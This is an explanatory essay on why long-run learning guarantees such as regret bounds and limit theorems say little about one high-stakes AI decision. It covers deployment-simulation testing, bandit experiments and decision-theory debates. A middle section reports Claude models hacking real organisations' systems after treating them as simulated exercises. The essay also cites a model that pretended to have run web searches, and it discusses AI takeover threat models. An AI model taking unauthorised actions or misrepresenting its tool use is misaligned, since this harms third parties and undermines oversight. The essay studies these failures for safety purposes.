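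*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, is the most direct attempt at representative trials. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after release, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts.

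The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but one was much further off. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall, because many rates barely changed.

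Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%.

### Learning without changing the weights

A model with frozen weights can still learn within its context window, the text it can take into account at once, because that text includes its earlier actions and their results. UCB1 is also a fixed program, and it learns only because it takes the history of payouts as input. Researchers can therefore have a language model choose repeatedly among slot machines and measure its regret.

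Language models explored poorly in the first tests. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose among five buttons, one of which gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped trying the best button altogether in more than 60% of 500-round runs. The only combination of model and prompt they tried that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a table of each button's average reward so far, which the researchers' software had calculated.

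Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested language models on an easier kind of problem, in which the model sees the reward every option would have given in each round. In most cases, including repeated games between models, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, but GPT-4 failed to achieve this in some simple cases.

Newer models do better, though they can fail in ways UCB1 can't. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), Austin, Suleman and Cheung had three models choose among three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. They changed only the labels, using random strings in some cases and misleading names in others, such as "Lowest" for the best option and "Highest" for the worst. The table shows regret as a share of the maximum, over three versions of the task, when each option always gave the same reward. Choosing at random would score 0.5.

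| Agent | Random labels | Misleading rank labels |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.71 to 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 to 0.47 | 0.79 to 1.00 |

Trying each option once would have shown which was best, yet in one version OLMo picked the worst option every time. Gemini was the most robust, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing task with a different kind of misleading label. All three models are much weaker than the best models of 2026, and Austin and colleagues ran each test only ten times, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems. But they show that a guarantee for every pair of slot machines, like UCB1's, doesn't carry over to a model that also reacts to the machines' names.

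A model does much better when an external calculator handles the arithmetic. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) tests a model that repeatedly chooses between two other agents, one better than the other. Without help, the model ended up mostly choosing the worse agent in 50% of runs, with an average regret of 20.0. With the UCB formula in its prompt, these figures fell to 23.3% and 13.5. When an external calculator worked out the scores, leaving the model to do little more than pick the highest, it never got stuck on the worse agent and its regret was 9.9, compared with 9.8 for UCB1 itself.

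### Training for low regret

Developers can also train a model to explore. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models play many runs of a decision problem, trained each model to imitate its lowest-regret runs, including the reasoning, and then repeated the process. The training runs had three options and 25 rounds, and the test runs were two to four times as long.

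On one set of problems where the model could see every option's payoff, training cut the average regret of Gemma-2-9b, a small open model, from 28.5 to 12.1, compared with 38.9 for a standard algorithm with a proven bound. But the trained model's worst run of 50 had a regret of 122, while the algorithm's worst had 55. On slot-machine problems, training brought the growth of Qwen3-8B's regret over 100 rounds close to that of a UCB algorithm, though its worst run had a regret of 187, against 55 for UCB. The difference in final regret between the trained and untrained Qwen3-8B was not statistically significant.

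A proven bound limits such runs, at least on average, but training a full-size model to imitate good runs provides no such bound. Park and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, their training turns a model with a single attention layer into a known algorithm with slowly growing regret. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) also covers only one layer.

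The context window is a further constraint. Gemma's was too short to run 100 rounds. A limit theorem can't hold for an agent that sees only its last w pulls, because it has finitely many possible memories. Either it keeps pulling the 0.5 lever at a constant rate, or it can stop pulling that lever for good, which is a mistake in worlds where the lever is the better one. Either way, its expected regret grows in proportion to time in some world.

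### Memory and continual learning

A short summary removes that limit. UCB1 needs only each lever's average reward and number of pulls, so with two levers, a model that can save four numbers outside its context window could in principle follow it for ever. Assistants such as ChatGPT can now carry notes from one conversation to the next, so long-run regret is a meaningful question for them again.

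Notes also make a model harder to test. Suppose a model fails only when its notes contain a particular outdated instruction, and one user in 1,000 has that note. A tester who starts every trial with empty notes will see no failures in 3 million trials, while the model may fail for those users every day. Representative trials would have to include realistic notes, but users and the model write those together after release.

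If the weights change as well, the 3/n bound doesn't carry over from one version to the next. Williams and colleagues studied conversations from four OpenAI releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about one every two months. A developer who updated the weights every day would have to repeat 3 million trials daily to keep the same assurance. UK AISI says it knows of no earlier work on how quickly models forget safety constraints during continual training, or on whether anyone can prove a limit on this forgetting.

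Behaviour in use can drift even when the weights are fixed. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's release than it changed from that model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during that time, so the drift didn't come only from what users asked.

### Resets

When an agent's actions change the world, the independent samples in online-to-batch conversion are whole episodes. They are independent only because someone restores the environment after each one, and nobody does this after release. The 3/n rule also depends on these resets.

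Suppose the workshop machine has an overdrive that earns 2 once and destroys the machine. In training episodes of 20 steps that always start with a sound machine, the best policy uses the overdrive on the last step, since nothing after that step counts. A developer could train an agent to follow this policy with zero regret over any number of episodes. Over 1,000 steps in a real workshop, the policy would earn about 20 and then nothing, while one that looked after the machine would earn about 910.

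Resets also hide damage that builds up slowly. If each run of an agent leaves behind 1 megabyte of temporary files, a terabyte disk fills up after a million runs. A tester who wipes the disk after every trial never sees the failure, no matter how many trials they run.

Testing on live systems would remove the problem, but the test could cause the harm it is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the responses of software tools, using about 120,000 real runs of a coding agent by OpenAI staff. This simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. Another model, asked to pick the real run out of a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. When the simulator didn't have these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

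### Models that took the real world for a test

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The prompts in all four cases included a statement that the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open, so the reset that testers had relied on did not exist.

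The testers wrongly assumed that nothing in the exercise could have lasting effects, and the models mostly acted as if that were true. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it thought the models had tended to discount strong evidence that their surroundings were real.

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, and sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or not. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly acted the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so Anthropic thinks it may have stopped by luck. A third, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was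 a real company but assumed attacking it was part of the exercise.

After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts. That rate is low mostly because exercises were rarely connected to the internet by mistake. When Anthropic rebuilt a similar situation as a test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. A failure can be very rare in a large sample and still be the usual result in a situation the sample hardly includes. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

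Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). So the mistaken connection wasn't necessary for such actions either.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30% of the rebuilt tests. Each time, the model had first stated, correctly, that its environment was simulated. The tests therefore can't show how often these models would do the same to a real system, and Anthropic is cautious about inferring that rate from them. It says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in use is an open research problem.

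## What a long-run guarantee says about one decision

A failure rate describes many trials, so someone facing a single decision may wonder how it applies to them. Charles Peirce gave this problem its classic form in 1878. A person must draw one card from either of two packs, one with 25 red cards and one black, the other with 25 black and one red. A red card brings eternal happiness and a black one everlasting woe. Everybody would choose the mostly red pack, but Peirce found it hard to explain why. He thought of a probability as a frequency in a long series, so the 25/26 chance of drawing red from that pack describes what would happen over many draws, and this person will draw only once.

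A longer life doesn't remove the difficulty, because everyone makes a finite number of bets and can't be certain that the average will come out right. Peirce's example is a gambler who doubles the stake after every loss, so that the first win always leaves him 1 ahead. If he has 1,023 to spend, only ten losses in a row can stop him, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024 each time he starts again with a stake of 1. But his chance of doubling his money before that happens is only 37%.

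Peirce concluded that reasoning from probabilities makes sense only for someone who cares about more than their own fate. Such a person identifies with an unlimited community and picks the red pack because people who follow that rule will do well in 25 cases out of 26. In *Lowell Lecture VI* (1903), he still held that if a lady is afraid to board a steamer, it is a good argument to tell her that only one passage in thousands brings serious harm. But he called it "a serious error of logic" to tell her that the theory of probability shows what is wise in an individual case.

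Putnam, in *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, found this answer unbelievable. Someone who faces torture picks the red pack mainly for their own sake. If long-run success were the only reason to be reasonable, that reason would also weaken towards the end of a person's life, when few bets remain. Replying that happiness is more likely with the red pack doesn't help, because the question was why anyone should expect what is likely. Putnam concluded that the obligation to act on the probabilities is primitive and has no further explanation.

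If Putnam is right, someone who knows the odds doesn't need a long run to act on them. The person in Peirce's puzzle knows the odds because they have counted the cards. But an owner who knows only that a learning agent will eventually do well doesn't know the odds for its next action.

### A hundred bets instead of one

Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) argues that repetition alone doesn't make a risky decision safer. Samuelson had offered some colleagues a bet on one coin toss, in which they would either win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please, but was willing to take 100 such bets.

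Over 100 tosses, the colleague would lose money only by winning 33 or fewer, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,300. Samuelson nonetheless proved that someone who maximizes expected utility, and who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to, must refuse the whole series. Such a person would prefer to skip the last toss, whatever their wealth before it. So they prefer 99 tosses to 100, 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

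Suppose each extra $100 is worth half as much to the colleague as the $100 before it. They would then pay about $17 to get out of one bet, and about $1,700 to get out of 100. The chance of losing several thousand dollars is tiny, but the loss would be so bad for them that it outweighs the likely profit. Splitting one bet into 100 smaller ones, each with $2 to win and $1 to lose, works much better than taking 100 full-size bets. The most they can lose is then $100, and the series is worth about $49 to them, close to its average profit of $50.

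The condition about wealth matters, as Samuelson warned in a footnote. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) showed that refusing a single good bet but accepting a long series of them can be consistent with expected utility, and that this is even quite common. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) explains that Ross's result requires a limit on how bad losses can be and no limit on how good gains can be. Under the standard assumption that people become less cautious as they get richer, Whelan found that accepting a longer series generally requires more wealth. With one common utility function, a person needs wealth of $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets and $1,103 to accept eleven.

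Samuelson also rejected the rule of choosing whatever will probably leave you better off, because it can rank options in a circle. Suppose option X has a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100. Option Z has a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. X will probably beat doing nothing, and doing nothing will probably beat Z, yet Z has a 74% chance of beating X. A theorem that holds with probability 1−δ has the same weakness if it doesn't limit the loss in the remaining cases.

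### Any first action is compatible with a limit guarantee

Suppose an owner must decide whether to let an agent take one high-stakes action, and knows only that the agent is asymptotically optimal. On the strictest view, the owner has learned nothing about that action. In the class of all computable worlds, the argument that an asymptotically optimal agent can waste a million steps also shows that it can take any first action and then start afresh. So for every possible first action, some agent takes it and still has the guarantee.

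This argument is sound, and it applies to sensible agents as well as perverse ones. UCB1 is a good algorithm, but it has no basis for choosing before it has any data, so whether it starts with the 0.5 machine or the 0.6 machine depends on how the levers are numbered.

The view is less convincing when the agent has been learning for a long time before the important decision, because the theorem may then give the owner some evidence of how much the agent has probably learned.

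### The theorem as evidence about the algorithm

Programmers make a similar inference when they choose software. Suppose one sorting program takes a number of steps proportional to n log n for a list of n items, and another takes a number proportional to n². Most programmers would expect the first program to be faster on long lists, and they are usually right, although these facts imply nothing about lists of any particular length. If the first program takes 100 × n × log₂ n steps and the second takes n², the first is faster for lists of more than about 1,000 items.

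How strongly a proof of slowly growing regret suggests a good start depends on which learning algorithms people write. Suppose that 90% of the algorithms that do well early on have such a proof, and only 30% of those that start badly do. An owner who thought a good start was as likely as a bad one should then raise the odds of a good start to 3 to 1 on hearing of a proof. The proof is useful evidence, but it still leaves a one in four chance of a bad start.

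A long-run guarantee is fairly good evidence about an agent's early decisions on slot machines, but much weaker evidence elsewhere. After 1,000 pulls on the 0.5 and 0.6 machines, when UCB1's bound is still vacuous, its regret is only about half that of choosing by coin toss. The convergence theorem for Q-learning, however, covers both a version that needs 900 updates and one that needs 10^100. The published algorithm with the best long-run rate for episodic MDPs has no basis for its choices in runs shorter than about 68 million episodes. Its designers were trying to improve the rate, which gave them little reason to avoid enormous constants.

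Nobody can try out an irreversible decision first, the way a programmer who doubts the constants can time a program on a short list. Low regret is also the wrong quality to look for in a final decision. UCB1 sometimes pulls the lever with the lower average to learn more about it, which makes sense when many pulls remain but not on the last pull, because the information can no longer be used.

For a last pull, the owner should ignore UCB1's score and choose the lever with the better average. Researchers call the expected loss from that choice simple regret. After 130 pulls of each lever, simple regret is about 0.005, because the choice is wrong about 5% of the time and a wrong choice lowers the expected reward by 0.1.

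### A bound for the agent's whole life

An owner who doesn't want to rely on indirect evidence can ask for a finite-time bound in which T is the number of steps the agent will ever take. The bound would have to include all its constants and be well below the worst possible loss at that T. It would also have to compare the agent with the best policy from the first step, so that it includes the full loss from any trap, and cover worlds that contain the traps the agent might meet.

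Even a bound like that can be too coarse if it limits only total expected regret. Over a million pulls, the best policy on the two slot machines earns about 600,000. If one wrong move at the start could end the agent's run, a 1 in 10,000 chance of making that move would add about 60 to the expected regret. The formula for the best long-run algorithms gives a regret of about 68 after a million pulls, simply from finding out which lever is better. A cap that allows for this harmless learning would also allow a chance of immediate ruin of about 1 in 8,800.

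The owner therefore needs a separate limit on the probability of ruin. Where trials are harmless, the agent can meet a very low limit with surprisingly few extra trials. Cutting the chance of misranking the two machines from 5% to one in a million takes about 1,100 pulls of each instead of 130. Where a trial can itself be fatal, the agent can't safely run the trials it would need to become that confident. The guarantees for agents that ask a mentor come closest to what the owner needs because they cap the extra risk over the whole run, but the cap becomes small only for very long runs.

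If the agent acts only once, T is 1, and no policy can guarantee better than even odds in the two-button worlds. A useful bound for one action is possible only if the designer can rule out one of the worlds in advance, or at least has reason to think it unlikely.

### A prior and expected utility

The designer could express such reasons as a probability for every possible world and have the agent take the action with the highest expected utility. This makes Peirce's puzzle easy, because the red pack gives a 25/26 chance of happiness and the other pack gives 1/26. It also handles the first step of a longer run, because a Bayes-optimal agent weighs what it might learn from an action against what it might lose. No policy does better on average over the prior.

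A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes return averaged over the worlds in its prior, but it acts in only one of them. Suppose the prior gives a 99% chance that button A is the good one, but it is actually the bad one. Pressing A is still Bayes-optimal, even though the agent immediately loses everything.

A universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable world, doesn't protect against this sort of mistake, as Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015. Their construction can make almost any policy Bayes-optimal. In the slot machine example, suppose the policy is to pull the 0.5 lever forever. For each world in the prior, the construction adds a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. The twin might get 99% of the pair's weight and the original 1%.

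Every computable world still has some weight, so the prior is still universal. The agent expects about 0.5 a step if it follows the policy and at most 0.01 if it departs, because it assigns a 99% chance to being in a world that gives zero reward after a departure. It therefore keeps pulling the 0.5 lever. No reward it receives can change these odds, because a world and its twin behave identically while the agent follows the policy. The same construction works for any computable policy, as long as the agent always expects more than 0.01 a step from following it.

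According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, bad priors like these make AIXI "misbehave drastically". Any measure of intelligence that depends on such a prior is therefore subjective. The thesis also examines a weaker standard, Pareto optimality, which a policy meets if no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in some. Every policy meets this standard across the class of all computable worlds, because for any two policies, some world rewards the first and punishes the second from the point where they differ.

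These results matter beyond AIXI because *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* takes AIXI as its starting point. A prior can cause trouble without being as contrived as one full of vengeful twins. If the agent earns 0.5 a step and an untried lever would earn it 0.6, a 17% suspicion that the lever leads to permanent ruin is enough to stop the agent from ever trying it. The agent then keeps this belief because it never tests it.

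### The 2018 dispute over giving up asymptotic optimality

Vanessa Kosoy calls this problem "Bayesian paranoia". It came up in 2018, when a critic of her research agenda responded to the example of the two buttons. The critic thought the obvious answer was to maximize expected utility with a well-chosen prior instead of looking for guarantees that hold in every world of a class. The critic wrote that asymptotic optimality suits bounded problems but "can't apply to civilization-level steering problems".

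Kosoy agreed that one could drop regret bounds and study algorithms that approach Bayes-optimality, but thought it would be a mistake. First, even approximate Bayes-optimality seemed computationally tractable mainly for classes of worlds that are learnable anyway. Second, she argued that agents that can reason outcompete agents that run on instinct, and that human intelligence evolved in a narrow range of surroundings but works in many others. This is easier to explain if intelligence is effective in all or most worlds than if it is effective only on average over a huge collection of them. She also pointed out that we worry a hostile AI would succeed in this universe, not just in some hypothetical ones.

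The critic replied that success in our world needn't be a coincidence, because evolution produces many priors and keeps the ones that work here. An animal with such a prior would do well without any guarantee for other worlds. This seems a good answer to the charge of coincidence, but it doesn't explain why a simple prior that works in our universe exists at all. The participants came to treat that as a fact that needs explaining, and Bayesian theory alone doesn't explain it for agents with limited computing power.

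Kosoy also argued that some optimism is part of rationality and has a good track record. Early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world, and they went ahead. This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because if an experiment had destroyed the world, nobody would have survived to record it.

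She tentatively suggested a way to build optimism into a prior. The designer multiplies each world's weight by e^(−β × regret), where regret is what the agent would lose in that world by acting on the finished prior, and β sets the degree of optimism. Because the finished prior appears in its own definition, the designer has to look for one that satisfies the formula. In the two-button worlds with equal starting weights and β = 10, one solution (ignoring the small random errors that the full definition adds) gives 99.995% of the weight to the world where A is good. An agent with this prior presses A and would lose everything in the other world, so the formula divides that world's weight by e^10, or about 22,000. Another solution makes the agent just as sure of B.

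The critic called the idea a hack because it assumes that the world is good to the agent "in a magical fashion". The example supports this criticism, since the agent becomes almost certain about the buttons without having learned anything about them. The critic preferred to rely on specific features of our universe: physical laws are the same everywhere, most predictable effects of an action stay local and then die out, and a small thing is often a good model of a large one, as a city is of a nation. Kosoy found these principles reasonable, but neither Kosoy nor the critic had a formal theory of how to use them.

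When someone has to decide about one action, the critic's approach gives an answer for that action and a list of assumptions that others can examine. An asymptotic regret bound gives neither. But the answer can only be as good as the prior, and the critic conceded that directly specifying the right prior seems hard.

### Safe with probability 1, but only in the limit

Safety guarantees have the same gap between the limit and a lifetime. Michael Cohen proved that a certain agent becomes "benign" in the limit with probability 1, and then wrote *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes the danger of an agent taking over the world and removing anyone who might interfere, so that it can give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its life. Cohen wanted an agent that was safe for its entire lifetime, because a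 guarantee about the limit doesn't exclude a disaster on the first day.

Cohen argued that nobody can prove an agent will always be safe with probability 1, even if it learns human values correctly. Some sequence of observations would convince such an agent that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a positive probability that they will write that sequence. In the long run the share of flipped bits settles at a tiny value, which a competent learner should cope with, so the argument doesn't threaten safety in the limit. Cohen was willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays, and asked whether designers could aim for something stronger than safety in the limit but weaker than the impossible guarantee.

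In reply, one reader pointed to PAC bounds, though these are probably available only for restricted classes such as MDPs. Kosoy pointed to her delegating agent, whose regret bound accounts for losses during learning if its advisor meets certain conditions.

The cosmic-ray argument shows only that the risk isn't zero. If the fatal sequence needed 1,000 particular bits to flip, each with an independent chance of 1 in 10^10, its probability would be 10^−10,000, which an owner can treat as zero. An owner needs to know whether the probability of disaster over the agent's life is 10^−10,000 or 10^−2, and a statement that holds with probability 1 in the limit is compatible with either.

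### Many copies and many small decisions

A developer who runs a million copies of one agent has a real version of Peirce's community. No single copy has a long run, but the developer sees a million results. If each copy makes one decision with a 1% chance of a costly error, and the errors are independent, almost exactly 1% of the copies will fail, and the developer can budget for that.

Many small decisions by one agent can have the same effect, as in Samuelson's subdivided bet. Suppose an agent has $100,000 to spend and each purchase has a 1% chance of being a fraud that loses all the money paid. If the agent spends everything on one purchase, it has a 1% chance of losing it all. If it makes 10,000 purchases of $10, the average loss is still $1,000, but the chance of losing more than $2,000 is practically zero.

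Averaging over many decisions works only if the errors are mostly independent. If all 10,000 purchases go through the same dishonest seller, the agent has in effect made one decision. Copies of one model share the same weights, so an input that misleads one of them will probably mislead the others. Different models from one developer may share mistakes too. For example, several Claude models mistook real systems for simulated ones. If any two copies' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average result of a million copies is only as predictable as the average of ten independent ones. With a correlation of 1, it is no more predictable than the result of a single copy.

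Correlation has the opposite effect when a single failure is enough to ruin everything. Suppose each of a million copies has a one in a million chance of causing a worldwide disaster. The chance of a disaster is 63% if their errors are independent, but only one in a million if they all fail together or not at all. Adding independent copies increases this kind of risk, just as adding full-size bets did for Samuelson's colleague.

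Many copies can therefore substitute for a long run only if each copy can do limited damage and their errors are largely independent. Under these conditions, the copies can also learn from each other. The critic in the 2018 discussion noted that when many copies try different strategies, the successful ones can take over the resources of those that fail. This requires failed copies to leave some resources behind.

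### What developers rely on instead

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 that a safety case could use is empirical, mainly replayed conversations, transcript searches and rebuilt incidents. None of it rests on a regret bound or a limit theorem. A safety case can also argue that a system couldn't do serious harm even if it tried, because it lacks the ability or because people and monitoring software would stop it.

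UK AISI lists ways a model that does well in training can still act unsafely. The inputs may change, an adversary may find the worst possible prompt, or human oversight may fail. Measured rates are good evidence about situations like those in the sample. But for one high-stakes action in a situation unlike any test or transcript, a developer has to judge what the model will probably do and how bad a mistake would be, which amounts to a prior and a utility.
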